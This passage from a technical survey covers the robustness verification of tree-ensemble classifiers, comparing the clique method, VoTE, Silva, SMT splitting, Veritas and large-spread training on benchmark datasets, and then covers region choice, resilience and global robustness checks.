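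Chen and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets with boosted trees from XGBoost. They scaled all features to between 0 and 1 and averaged the results over 500 inputs per dataset. Where MILP was very slow, they ran it on only 50. The results for ordinarily trained models were:

| Dataset | Features | Trees | Exact r* | Lower bound ÷ r* | MILP time | Clique time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
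| breast-cancer | 10 | 4 | 0.210 | 0.99 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s | 12 |
| diabetes | 8 | 20 | 0.049 | 0.86 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s | 3.4 |
| ijcnn1 | 22 | 60 | 0.030 | 0.87 | 4.64 s | 0.101 s | 46 |
| covtype | 54 | 80 | 0.028 | 0.79 | 355 s | 3.39 s | 105 |
| webspam | 254 | 100 | 0.00076 | 0.66 | 47.2 s | 0.404 s | 117 |
| MNIST | 784 | 200 | 0.011 | 1.00 | 367 s | 5.14 s | 71 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 200 | 0.014 | 0.86 | 1,150 s | 11.8 s | 97 |
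| HIGGS | 28 | 300 | 0.0028 | 0.79 | 68 min | 1.29 s | 3,163 |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 784 | 1,000 | 0.057 | 0.81 | 23.0 s | 0.585 s | 39 |

The published speedup for ijcnn1 is 4.6, but the published times give 46.

For models trained to be robust, the bounds were between 0.70 and 1.00 of r*, and the speedups ranged from about 4 to 2,511. One of these models uses 200 trees to recognize MNIST digits. At ε = 0.2, a fifth of the brightness scale, the method proved that the model classifies 78% of the test images correctly and robustly. It took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about 10 minutes for MILP. At these rates, all 10,000 test images would take 35 hours with the method and about 70 days with MILP.

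The comparison with MILP is a little uneven, because MILP computes r* exactly while the clique method computes only a lower bound. The experiments don't include the lower bound that MILP can return if it is stopped early. That bound would probably not help much on the larger models, because solving the linear relaxation alone took longer than the whole clique method on every dataset. On the ordinary MNIST model, the relaxation took 332 seconds.

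The relaxation's bounds were also much worse. They were exact in the three-tree example, but on these models they reached at most about 31% of r*. For the robust MNIST model, the relaxation gave a bound of 0.019 and the clique method gave 0.253, while the exact value, found by MILP, was 0.264.

The path version of step 4 gave slightly better bounds. For the ordinary HIGGS model, the bound rose from 0.79 to 0.82 of r*, but the time rose from 1.29 to 22.1 seconds. For the robust ijcnn1 model, the bound rose more, from 0.89 to 0.97 of r*, and the time barely changed.

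Some of the ratios are approximate. For covtype, HIGGS and the ten-class versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the ratios use a lower bound averaged over 500 inputs and an r* averaged over 50. If those 50 were unusually easy or hard to attack, the ratio would be inaccurate.

A bigger limitation is that all the results are for boosted trees. The method also applies to random forests, but the speedups may differ. Gerlach and colleagues found that forests generally took longer to verify than boosted trees, although they used MILP. Forests also often have much deeper trees than the ones in these experiments, which had a maximum depth of 8. Deeper trees can have more leaves in the region, which gives each merge more combinations to list.

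### What a loose bound costs

A loose bound never certifies a fragile input as robust, but it can leave a robust input without a proof. If the bound for an input is 0.66r*, the method can't prove robustness for any ε between 0.66r* and r*. The robust MNIST model classifies 98% of the test images correctly, but the method could verify only 78%. Some of the correctly classified images it couldn't verify have counterexamples within 0.2, and others may be robust, but the bound doesn't show which.

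An attack can settle some of these cases by finding a counterexample, but attacks can be loose too. When Chen and colleagues ran Opt-attack on the same models, the nearest counterexamples it found for the ordinary MNIST model were at an average distance of 0.070, more than six times the average r*. The attack and the lower bound alone would show that the average r* is between 0.011 and 0.070, but not that it is at the lower end. A practical way to close such gaps is to run the clique method first and use MILP only for the inputs it leaves undecided.

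Loose bounds can also distort comparisons between models. On covtype, robust training raised the average r* by 64%, from 0.028 to 0.046, but raised the lower bound by only 45%, from 0.022 to 0.032.

Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, compared the clique method, which they call MERGE, with their own search method, Veritas. They used an MNIST model with 50 trees of depth 5 and gave each method ten seconds per bound. Veritas produced a tighter bound on the ensemble's output in all 12,600 calculations. But the tighter bounds led to a larger proved distance in only 15.5% of the searches, because the binary search uses only the sign of each bound.

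The difference was much larger for questions about bigger regions. Devos and colleagues limited features to random ranges and asked for the model's highest output, 2,160 times for each of four datasets. They measured the gap between each method's upper and lower bounds on this output. The gap was at most half the upper bound in 3% to 11% of cases for MERGE, compared with 69% to more than 95% for Veritas. This is partly because MERGE originally had no lower bound, and the one Devos and colleagues added, the sum of each group's lowest value, is crude. Still, MERGE seems to work best when the region is small and touches few leaves.

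They attribute MERGE's weakness to how it merges trees. With T = 2, an ensemble of 200 trees has at most eight levels, but the work per level can grow exponentially, so the method often stalls after the first few levels. It also doesn't choose merges that are likely to improve the bound, and may spend time on pairs like A and B. If it stops before all the trees are in one group, it can't produce a counterexample, because the lowest values in different groups may belong to different inputs.

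### Other boxes and single features

The method works for any box, not just one centred on an input. Only the first step changes, where the program drops the leaves that don't overlap the box. The method could therefore check rules like Kumar's deep-water rule for lateral spreading.

The method can't directly handle conditions that link several features, such as the one-hot rule for categories. Ignoring such a rule keeps robustness proofs correct but may make the bound lower than necessary.

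Chen and colleagues also use boxes to find unimportant features. They let one feature take any value, fix the others, and check whether the class can change. If it can't, the feature is unimportant at that input. An exact check is easy because only one feature varies, so the theorem's second term applies with d = 1.

Features that are each unimportant by this definition can't always be ignored together, because changing several at once may change the class. At (4, 6), for example, x1 and x2 are both unimportant, but moving to (3, 4) changes the class.

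That requires a different box, which fixes some features and lets all the others take any value. If the class can't change in this box, the fixed features are "anchor features", which guarantee the prediction just as a core at ε = 0 does.

On MNIST, Chen and colleagues measured how far each pixel can change on its own without changing the prediction. For many pixels, no brightness value changes the prediction. For the ordinary model, a very small change to some pixels might be enough to change it, while the robust model was less sensitive. These results are specific to one image, whereas the usual importance scores for trees measure how much each feature helped during training. Those scores also offer no guarantee, and they gave some importance to more pixels.

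### Norms other than L∞

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, extend the method to other norms. For a single tree, each feature still moves just far enough to enter its interval, and the program combines the moves using the chosen norm. The box x1 ≤ 3 and x2 ≤ 4 requires moves of 1 and 2 from (4, 6), so its distance is 2 under L∞, 3 under L1 and √5 (about 2.24) under L2. L2, or straight-line distance, doesn't fit into linear arithmetic, but it is no harder to handle here than the other norms.

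For an ensemble, the graph needs an extra check because the region is no longer a box. Under L1, it is a diamond in two dimensions. Leaf B1, with x2 ≤ 4, is at distance 2 from (4, 6), and leaf C1, with x1 ≤ 3, is at distance 1. The two leaves overlap and both meet the diamond of radius 2, but the nearest point in both is (3, 4), at distance 3. Without the check, the graph would have an edge between them even though no input in the region reaches both.

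Wang and colleagues fix this by computing each clique's intersection box and that box's distance from the input, and dropping the clique if the distance is more than ε. This takes O(d) time per clique.

The bound from partial merging can be looser than under L∞, because the groups must share the allowed change but the bound lets each group use all of it. In the example with an L1 distance of 2, the input is robust, but merging any two trees still gives a total of −1. If A and C are merged, reaching their lowest value of 0 requires changing x1 by 1, and reaching B's lowest value of −1 requires changing x2 by 2. These changes add up to 3, which exceeds the limit, but the bound accounts for this only when all three trees are merged.

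Wang and colleagues compared this method with MILP on five two-class problems under L1, using ensembles of 20 trees trained to be robust. They merged trees in groups of three for two levels. On four of the datasets, the share of test inputs that the model misclassified or the method couldn't prove robust was the same as with MILP. On the fifth, MNIST images of 2 or 6, it was 8.8%, compared with 8.6% for MILP. The method was 2 to 8 times faster than MILP, a much smaller speedup than Chen and colleagues report for large ensembles, because MILP took less than a tenth of a second per input with only 20 trees.

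The choice of norm can also determine whether a fast exact method is possible. This is clearest for ensembles of stumps, which are trees with a single test. Under L∞, each feature can change by up to ε regardless of the others, so a fast exact method can find the worst value for each feature separately and add up the results. Under L0, which limits the number of changed features, a fast exact method can compute how much each feature could lower the total and pick the largest reductions.

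Under L1 and L2, the problem is NP-complete even for stumps. Wang and colleagues prove this using the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items that fit in a bag of limited capacity. Each feature is an item, the change needed to cross its threshold is the item's weight, the resulting drop in the total is its value, and the allowed distance is the bag's capacity. They also give an approximate method that rounds the distances to a grid, always in the safe direction. Under L1, its results on ensembles of 20 stumps were almost the same as MILP's, and it was 40 to 120 times faster.

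Robustness under one norm may be weak evidence of robustness under another. The stump ensembles had been trained for robustness under L∞, but many were fragile under L0. On the diabetes data, every correctly classified test input had a counterexample that changed just one of the eight features. For 26% of the MNIST test images of 2 or 6, the model was either already wrong or could be made wrong by changing a single pixel.

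## Other verifiers, and training ensembles that are easy to verify

When a solver times out, the input stays undecided, and the clique method can also leave it undecided if its bound is too loose. A verifier built for trees may still decide it, because it can work directly with the leaf boxes instead of solving a general formula. Another option is to train the ensemble to be easy to verify.

### Splitting the region into smaller boxes

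The first version of VoTE lists every combination of leaves, one per tree, that some input in the region can reach. It goes through the trees in turn, splits the current box of inputs at each test and abandons a path once its box is empty. At each test it tries the smaller piece first, because small pieces tend to become empty sooner. On MNIST forests, this was 4 to 11 times as fast as always taking the left branch or always taking the right. Even so, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani could verify MNIST models only when they limited the noise to one 5 × 5 pixel window at a time.

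Listing every combination is often unnecessary, because many of them give the same class. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, therefore add a quick check before each split:

1. Compute a lower and an upper bound on each class's total in the box, treating the trees separately.
2. If the bounds prove that the class can't change, the box passes. If they prove that the original class can't win anywhere in the box, every input in it is a counterexample.
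3. Otherwise, split the box along the leaves of the next tree and repeat the check on each piece.

After the last tree, each piece has exactly one leaf per tree, so the check always gives a definite result.

In the three-tree example at ε = 1.5, the bounds only show that the total lies between −1 and 3. Splitting along tree A gives two pieces. Where x1 is at most 5, A and B output +1, so the total is at least 1. Where x1 is above 5, C must output +1, so the total is exactly 1. Both pieces pass, so VoTE doesn't have to split along B or C.

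For a collision-detection forest with 25 trees of depth 15, the quick check cut the verification time from 1,637 seconds to 2. It also made it possible to verify MNIST images when all 784 pixels could change by up to 1. A forest with 25 trees of depth 10 then took 12 seconds for all 10,500 test images. With 50 trees it took 7,636 seconds, and a boosted model of the same size took 23,292. VoTE didn't finish with 75 trees of depth 10. In one of the slower runs, a single image took up 34% of the time, so timing a few images may not give a good estimate of the total time.

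These times also weaken the case for SAT solvers. Gisolfi compared TEA with the older VoTE. For 25 trees of depth 10, TEA took 8,900 seconds to check as many MNIST images as the newer VoTE checked in 12 seconds. The forests and computers were different, but those differences are unlikely to explain a factor of more than 700. TEA's remaining advantage is that a separate program can check its proofs.

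### Silva and abstract interpretation

*Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) presents Silva, a verifier that uses a similar loop. Abstract interpretation is a technique from program analysis that runs a program on whole sets of inputs at once. It describes the sets by simple shapes such as boxes, and when a shape can't match a set exactly, it uses a larger one that contains the set.

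For each box, Silva computes a range of possible scores for every class. It rules out a class whose highest score is below another class's lowest. With the ranges 4 to 6, 0 to 2, 5 to 7 and 1 to 4, only the first and third classes remain. If only the original class remains, the box contains no counterexamples. If the original class is ruled out, every point in the box is a counterexample. Otherwise, Silva splits the box. Like TEA, it counts a tie as a change of class.

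Ranzato and Zanella prove that this method is sound and complete if the shapes can represent every test in the trees exactly. Boxes can represent tests on a single feature exactly. They suggest octagons, which can also have diagonal sides, for some oblique trees. The clique method has no such extension, but Silva implements only boxes.

They compared Silva with the newer VoTE on the 10,000 standard MNIST test images at ε = 1:

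| Model | Trees | Depth | Silva | VoTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 25 | 10 | 20 s | 11 s |
| Random forest | 50 | 10 | 4,353 s | 7,704 s |
| Random forest | 75 | 5 | 8,289 s, 0.8% undecided | over 7 hours |
| Boosted trees | 75 | 10 | 6 s | 116 s |
| Boosted trees | 100 | 10 | 147 s | 974 s |
| Boosted trees | 150 | 10 | 9,459 s, 0.8% undecided | over 7 hours |

For the two models with undecided images, Silva had a limit of 60 seconds per image.

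Each tool verified its own models, trained with the same settings. The share of robust images differed by up to 3.6 percentage points between them, and Ranzato and Zanella couldn't say why. In *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021) criticize the comparison for using different models and time limits. They built a converter so that both tools could run on the same models, and tested it by converting each model back and comparing it with the original. They found that Silva's files store leaf values as whole numbers, which Silva rescales during analysis, so VoTE had to rescale them too.

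Verification time can depend far more on the model than on the tool. VoTE took about two hours on a forest with 50 trees of depth 10, both in its developers Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's experiments and in Ranzato and Zanella's. On a boosted model of that size, it took 23,292 seconds in Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's experiments and only 5 in Ranzato and Zanella's. The model that took longer to verify was robust at 16% of the images, and the other at 92%. The difference may be due to the learning rate, which controls how much each new tree contributes. Ranzato and Zanella used the default, while Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had raised it to 0.5 in their earlier work.

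The way the trees' outputs are combined can also affect verification time. Silva took 41 seconds for a forest of 50 trees of depth 5 that votes, but 663 seconds for one that averages. At depth 25 there was hardly any difference, probably because most leaves then contain a single class.

Boosted trees can be harder to verify than forests. On a dataset of electric motor measurements with 48 features and 11 classes, Silva took 24,699 seconds for 30 boosted trees of depth 7, but 1,459 seconds for a forest with 35 trees of depth 20. For one of the boosted models, a single input took about 23 minutes.

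VoTE and Silva also differ in memory use. Silva keeps a list of boxes that can become very long. VoTE finishes one piece before starting the next, so its memory use grows only linearly with the number of trees, which makes it practical to check many inputs in parallel on one machine.

### Dividing an SMT query

Devos and colleagues also split SMT queries into smaller regions. They first prune the branches that inputs in the region can't reach, then run the solver with a time limit. If it times out, they split the region in two at the threshold that makes the most leaves unreachable, and repeat this on each half. If both halves are unsatisfiable, so is the whole query. The halves can run on different machines, and if the user stops early, the proofs for the finished regions remain valid. The unfinished regions show where the query is hard, and an expert may recognize that some contain only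 impossible inputs and exclude them.

They tested this on an MNIST model with 50 boosted trees, allowing each pixel to change by less than 10. Each of the 2,250 queries finished in 10 to 45 seconds. Where no counterexample existed, the SMT method always proved it, while Chen and colleagues' method failed to in 5.7% of cases. Pruning alone was enough here, since it removed about 80% of the 5,000 leaves. Splitting helped more with questions that don't start from a particular input, such as whether one extra word in a video's title can change its predicted number of views a hundredfold. On a sample of 50 such questions, splitting eliminated all the timeouts.

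The main reason to keep using SMT is that a query can include almost any condition. In another test, Devos and colleagues limited each pixel's change to less than 75 and the sum of all changes to less than 3,000. They also required the model to be at least 99% confident in the wrong digit. The SMT method proved that no such image existed in 36.3% of cases where the clique method couldn't. The clique method didn't account for the sum limit or the confidence requirement, so this result mostly reflects its narrower scope.

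Splitting doesn't remove every timeout. Using a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, they searched for two people who differ only in sex but get opposite predictions, each with a confidence of at least p. The solver found such pairs up to p = 0.8 and proved there were none above 0.85. In between, it didn't finish within 20 minutes. Solvers are often slowest near the point where a query changes from satisfiable to unsatisfiable, which for robustness is ε = r*.

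### Veritas: following the most promising leaves

Devos and colleagues later replaced the solver with a search. Their verifier Veritas chooses one leaf per tree and always continues from the most promising partial choice. To find the lowest possible total, it gives each partial choice a score:

```
score  =  values of the leaves chosen so far
          + for each remaining tree, its lowest leaf value
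            that still fits the current box
```

The remaining trees may not be able to take all their lowest values at once, so the score is never higher than the best total the choice can lead to. This is the principle of A*, a standard search algorithm also common in route planning.

At ε = 2 in the three-tree example, the search starts with a score of −3, because each tree can output −1 somewhere in the region. The numbering of the leaves is the same as before:

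| Step | Partial choices and their scores |
|---|---|
| Choose a leaf of A | A1: 1 − 1 − 1 = −1; A2: −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 |
| Continue from A1 | A1, B1: −1; A1, B2: +1 |
| Continue from A1, B1 | A1, B1, C1: −1; A1, B1, C2: +1 |

The choice A1, B1, C1 is complete and no other has a lower score, so −1 is the lowest total. Its box, x1 ≤ 3 and x2 ≤ 4, contains the counterexample (3, 4). At ε = 1.5, the scores of A1 and A2 are both +1, so Veritas proves robustness after the first step.

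If Veritas has to stop early, the lowest score among the partial choices it has not yet extended is a valid lower bound on the total. To find counterexamples sooner, it can give less weight to the estimate for the remaining trees, which favours choices that are nearly complete. A complete choice always corresponds to a real input, so its total is an upper bound on the lowest total. The two bounds meet if the search has enough time, and enough memory to store all the partial choices it may come back to.

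Veritas proved that its distance was the exact r* in 99% of the searches on the MNIST model used to compare it with the clique method. It usually reached the clique method's best bound before the clique method did, and in 59% of the calculations it was more than 1,000 times faster. In the tests with random feature ranges, ensembles of 25 to 500 trees and a 30-second limit, Veritas found the exact maximum output three to five times as often as the clique method. It also accepts extra conditions, such as the one-hot rule, if it can check whether a partial choice can still satisfy them.

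### Keeping the thresholds apart

All these methods can still take exponential time on an ordinary ensemble. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, avoid this by restricting the model. They call an ensemble "large-spread" if it meets this condition:

```
for every feature, any two thresholds in different trees
are more than 2ε apart
```

Thresholds within one tree can be arbitrarily close. A feature can move anywhere from xi − ε to xi + ε, a range of width 2ε, so it can cross thresholds in at most one tree. Changing one tree's output therefore never affects another tree, so the changes for several trees can be combined without conflict.

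The three-tree example is large-spread only for ε below 1, because trees A and C test x1 at 5 and 3. At ε = 1.5, no single perturbation can lower both trees' outputs, since lowering A's requires raising x1 and lowering C's requires reducing it. If A tested x1 ≤ 7 instead, the smallest gap between the trees' thresholds on either feature would be 4. Only C's output could then change at ε = 1.5, and checking each tree separately would be enough to prove the input robust.

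The proof that verification is NP-complete uses many trees that test the same features at the same threshold, 0.5. The large-spread condition rules out such trees, so the proof doesn't apply to large-spread ensembles.

For a two-class forest that votes, with an odd number m of trees, the check is short:

1. For each tree, find the distance to the nearest leaf with the other class. If it is more than ε, the tree can't change its vote.
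2. If fewer than (m + 1)/2 trees can change their votes, the input is robust.
3. Otherwise, take the (m + 1)/2 smallest distances and combine them. The input is robust if the result is more than ε.

Under L∞ the combined distance is the largest of the individual distances, under L1 it is their sum, and under L2 it is the square root of the sum of their squares. If two of three trees have to change, at distances 1 and 2, the input is robust at ε = 2.5 under L1 but not under L∞ or L2. The check is exact for all three norms and takes time proportional to the number of nodes plus the time to sort m distances. It also works for L0, but under a much stricter condition: no two trees may test the same feature at different thresholds.

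### What large-spread forests cost

Ordinary forests almost never meet the large-spread condition. Calzavara and colleagues trained forests with scikit-learn and found that any two trees violated it, because the trees used the same important features and thresholds. Discarding trees therefore didn't work. It might work for other forests, but Calzavara and colleagues prove that finding a large-spread subset of a given size is NP-hard.

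Their training program starts with an ordinary forest that has several times as many trees as needed. It picks trees from this forest one by one, each time choosing the tree that conflicts with those already picked on the fewest features. If two thresholds are too close, it lowers the smaller one and raises the larger one by a random amount. This can create new conflicts, so it repeats this step until none remain, or discards the tree if it reaches a limit first. For larger forests, it can also divide the features into groups and train a smaller forest on each.

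The results for forests with 101 trees of depth 6, at the largest ε tested, were:

| Dataset | ε | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust, ordinary | Robust, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| REWEMA (malware) | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

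"Robust" here means that the prediction is both correct and locally robust. The ranges are due to inputs for which Silva gave no answer within a second. The large-spread forests were at least as robust in every test, probably because a small change to the input can rarely affect many of their trees at once.

Accuracy fell slightly on the image datasets but by 9 or 10 percentage points on the other two. On REWEMA, the large-spread forest with 101 trees had an accuracy of 88%, the same as an ordinary forest with 25 trees of depth 4, so the restriction cancelled the benefit of the larger forest. With 25 trees, the loss was at most 2 points on all four datasets.

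Verification became much faster. CARVE, the program that runs the check, took 129 seconds and 0.03 GB of memory on the large-spread forest for the roughly 4,200 test images of the digits 2 and 6. With limits of 60 seconds and 64 GB per image, Silva took 14,448 seconds on an ordinary forest of the same size and left 190 images undecided. Raising the time limit to ten minutes still left 166 undecided. Both the verifier and the forest differed between the runs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from CARVE. Silva might also have been faster on the large-spread forest.

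Training took 137 seconds for the largest MNIST forest and about half an hour for the one on Webspam. The user has to choose ε before training, because the check is exact only if ε is less than half the smallest gap. A forest trained for ε = 0.005 may therefore need retraining before CARVE can verify it at 0.015.

### Large-spread boosted trees

Boosted trees are harder to handle because each tree adds a score to a total instead of casting a vote, so a nearby leaf may change the result less than a distant one. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) shows that whether this is a problem depends on the norm used to measure distance.

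Under L∞, changes to different features don't limit each other, so an attacker can push every tree in a large-spread ensemble to its worst reachable leaf at the same time. The fast tree-by-tree verifier, which adds up the lowest reachable value of each tree, therefore finds the exact minimum and is complete for these ensembles, although it is too weak for ordinary ones.

Under the other norms, a limited total change must be divided among the trees, as in the knapsack problem, and Calzavara and colleagues prove that verification is NP-hard even for large-spread boosted trees. The running time of their pseudo-polynomial algorithm grows moderately with the number of trees but also depends on the size of the numbers involved. They built the training method by extending LightGBM and report verification up to 100 times faster than existing methods for ordinary boosted trees.

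### Choosing a verifier

For an existing model, one can run the tree-by-tree bound first, then the clique method or Veritas with a time limit, and then an exact method on the inputs that are still undecided. Veritas has the advantage that it can also return counterexamples. Retraining is an option only if the loss of accuracy is acceptable, and the proofs then apply only to the new model.

The sizes in the table come from published tests, mostly with small perturbations, and are not fixed limits:

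| Model | Size tested | Result | Norm | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 50 trees, depth 10 | exact yes/no | L∞ | Silva or VoTE |
| Boosted trees | 100 trees, depth 10 | exact yes/no | L∞ | Silva or VoTE |
| Voting forest | 25 trees, depth 20 | exact yes/no with a checkable proof | L∞ | TEA |
| Voting forest | 100 trees, depth 6 | exact yes/no | L0 | SAT encoding by Izza and colleagues |
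| Boosted trees, with extra conditions | 50 trees | exact yes/no | L∞, L1 or both | SMT with pruning and splitting |
| Boosted trees | 1,000 trees, depth 4 | exact r* | L∞ | MILP |
| Voting forest | 100 trees, depth 5 | exact r* | L1 | MaxSAT |
| Averaging forest or boosted trees | 100 trees, depth 5 | exact r* | L1 | CPCF or MILP |
| Boosted trees | 300 trees, depth up to 8 | lower bound on r* | L∞ | clique method |
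| Boosted trees | 50 trees, depth 5 | lower bound on r*, usually exact | L∞ | Veritas |
| Tree ensemble trained to be robust | 20 trees | lower bound on r* | L1 | clique method of Wang and colleagues |
| Large-spread voting forest, two classes | 101 trees, depth 6 | exact yes/no | L∞, L1 or L2 | CARVE |
| Large-spread boosted trees, two classes | LightGBM models | exact yes/no | L∞; slower for others | method of Calzavara and colleagues |

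## What results at single inputs show, and checks over the whole input space

A proof of local robustness covers only one input and the region around it. Researchers usually run the verifier on a test set and report the share of inputs at which the model is robust. That share is easy to misread because it depends on the size of the regions, the accuracy of the model and the choice of test inputs.

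### Choosing the region

Gisolfi's study of radiation screening shows how much robustness results depend on the size of the region checked around each input. At US ports of entry, vehicles pass a radiation sensor, and officers inspect any that might carry a dangerous source. Many harmless materials also trigger the sensor, so a reliable model could spare officers many of these inspections by clearing harmless vehicles. Of the more than 100,000 test inputs that Gisolfi checked with TEA, 99.4% were robust when every feature could change by up to 0.001 standard deviations, but only 0.15% were robust when the limit was one standard deviation.

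Both figures describe the same model. Most of the drop happens between 0.0022 and 0.0046 standard deviations, where the region about doubles in width and the share of robust inputs falls from 95.5% to 36.2%. The share is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the region, and results for several sizes are more informative than a result for one.

When features have different scales, the allowed change can be measured in standard deviations or in interquartile ranges (the width of the middle half of a feature's values). Both can be misleading, for example in the radiation data, where several features take one value very often and are otherwise spread widely. If more than three quarters of a feature's values are identical, its interquartile range is zero and the feature can't change at all within the region. Gisolfi concludes that no choice is right for all features and suggests using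 different measures for different groups.

A region is easier to justify if it represents something real, such as the measurement error of a sensor. One can also use the proved distances to decide how precise a sensor has to be. In either case, the region should be small enough that the correct class stays the same throughout. If the correct class changes within the region, a model that is robust over the region must be wrong somewhere in it.

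Some questions almost completely determine which region of inputs to check. The physicists behind the radiation models wanted to know whether a dangerous source could escape detection just because a different vehicle carried it, so Gisolfi let about ten vehicle features change by up to three standard deviations and kept all the others fixed. Of six models with nearly the same accuracy (98.6% to 98.7%), three were robust at every test input, and the other three at more than 99.9% of them. In one counterexample, the same source would have been classified as safe in a slightly smaller vehicle with a slightly lighter load.

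Two of the three models that passed this test perfectly did worst when all features could change. With changes of up to a quarter of the interquartile range, only 45% and 47% of the threats they correctly detected were robust, compared with 93% to 95% for the other four models.

### Robust but wrong

A classifier that always predicts the same class is perfectly robust but useless. Gisolfi's vehicle collision forests had a milder version of this problem. With a maximum depth of 5, they were robust at 78% of the test inputs but only 82% to 83% accurate. At depth 20, they were 94% to 95% accurate but robust at only 30% to 31% of the inputs. On MNIST, however, the deeper forests were both more accurate and more robust.

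One remedy is to count only inputs at which the prediction is both correct and locally robust. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction "stable" if no allowed change can alter it, and "robust" if it is also correct. The share of inputs that are robust in this sense can't exceed the accuracy. Some papers report the stable share and others the robust share, so comparing their numbers requires checking which one each paper uses.

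Robustness at a wrong prediction can be actively harmful. When Gisolfi set the radiation models to raise false alarms for 1% of the harmless vehicles, one of the two best models gave these results, in which the interquartile range is the unit:

| Outcome | Robust at 0.25 | Robust at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detected | 94% | 52% |
| Threat missed | 86% | 7% |
| False alarm | 37% | 1% |
| Harmless vehicle cleared | 98% | 39% |

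At the smaller size, 86% of the missed threats are robust, so no change of that size would have made the model classify them as threats. The overall percentage of robust inputs would count these cases in the model's favour.

Gisolfi wants a model's correct predictions to be robust and its incorrect ones to be fragile, and looks for the region size that best separates the two. For this model's alarms, that size is 0.55 interquartile ranges, at which 85% of the true alarms are robust but only 8% of the false ones are. This is a sensible way to choose between models of similar accuracy. But this method fits the region to the model, so the resulting region can't replace one that comes from the application.

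### Other test sets and resilience

Calzavara and colleagues also object that the share of robust inputs can change a lot when the test inputs shift only slightly. They illustrate this with a small decision tree and two test sets that are close to each other and represent the data equally well. In one set 70% of the inputs are robust, but in the other only 40% are, because more of that set's inputs happen to lie near a class boundary.

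Part of this problem is sampling error, which larger test sets reduce. If 40% of 200 randomly drawn inputs are robust, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. With 10,000 inputs, it is about one. But however large the test set, a proof at x does not establish robustness at a neighbour z, because some inputs within ε of z are more than ε from x.

Calzavara and colleagues therefore propose a stricter property called resilience. An input is resilient if the prediction there is correct and robust, and the prediction is stable at every other input in a chosen neighbourhood. In their illustration, resilience is 40% for both test sets.

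Resilience verification first analyses the model, without any test data, to find a region of the input space where its predictions are certain to be stable. An input is then resilient if an ordinary verifier proves it robust and its whole neighbourhood lies inside that region. An ensemble has too many leaf combinations for the analysis to find the entire stable region, so it finds only part of it. It may therefore underestimate resilience but never overestimates it. The same analysis can also produce a model that declines to classify any input outside the part it found.

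None of this is necessary in the common case where the neighbourhood contains all inputs within a distance η of x and both distances use the L∞ norm. The perturbation regions of these neighbours together fill the box of radius ε + η around x. So x is resilient exactly when its prediction is correct and locally robust at ε + η, which any of the complete verifiers can check.

In the three-tree example, suppose +1 is the correct class for (4, 6). With ε = 1 and η = 0.5, this input is resilient because it is robust at 1.5. With η = 1 it is not resilient, because its neighbour (3, 5) still gets +1 but (3, 4), at distance 1 from that neighbour, does not. Computing r* for each test input would therefore determine its resilience for every η. A separate resilience analysis is more useful when the two distances use different norms, as in the illustration.

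### Global robustness

Resilience still covers only the area around each test input. To check the whole input space, a verifier can treat both the original and the changed input as variables. The formula then contains two copies of the ensemble, and the solver looks for two similar inputs with different outputs.

A global check has to look for something more serious than two neighbouring inputs with different classes, because such pairs exist at every class boundary.

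Gisolfi looks for large changes in the vote. A voting forest is globally robust in this sense if no class's vote count differs by k or more between any two inputs within ε of each other. TEA encodes the forest twice, once for each input, and links the copies through their thresholds. If the first input satisfies xi ≤ t, the second must satisfy xi ≤ t′ for every threshold t′ that is at least ε higher, and the same holds with the inputs swapped.

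The three-tree ensemble fails this test for k = 2, however small ε is, because the thresholds of several trees meet at a corner near (3, 4). All three trees vote +1 at (3.01, 4.01), but only tree A does at (3, 4). The ensemble passes for k = 3 at any ε, since every input gets at least one vote for +1.

Real forests also did badly. On the vehicle collision data, Gisolfi found global robustness only for very small ε and large k. Proving it took up to nearly two weeks for the largest model, while counterexamples usually took a reasonable time to find. On MNIST, forests of depth 5 passed only the weakest version of the property, which rules out a jump from no votes to all votes, and no deeper forest passed any version.

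Gisolfi's fairness test on the census data uses the same encoding. He ran it on ten forests of ten trees each, which differed only in their random seeds and had accuracies from 81% to 84%. He used TEA to prove that changing only a person's sex could never shift the vote by more than three trees in the best forest and six in the worst. A forest's accuracy gave little indication of this limit, so the proofs could help people choose between otherwise similar models.

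### Sensitivity to chosen features

*Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar question for ensembles that add up leaf values. A model is sensitive to a set of features if changing only those features, by any amount, can change the class of some input. In the three-tree example, changing x1 alone can change the class at (4, 4), so the ensemble is sensitive to x1. A test at (4, 6) would not reveal this, because changing x1 alone can't change the class there.

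A confidence gap p excludes changes between two uncertain predictions by requiring the predicted probability to go from at least 0.5 + p to at most 0.5 − p. With p = 0.15, it must fall from 65% or more to 35% or less. This is the same as requiring the total to fall from at least 0.62 to at most −0.62, so the formula doesn't need the exponential function that turns totals into probabilities.

The problem is NP-hard even for a single feature and trees of depth 3. As in the proof by Kantchelian and colleagues, each clause of a SAT formula becomes a small tree, and the total is positive only if every clause holds. The new proof also adds a variable v and a clause that requires v to be true. The total is always negative when v is false, so changing v can change the class exactly when the original formula has a solution.

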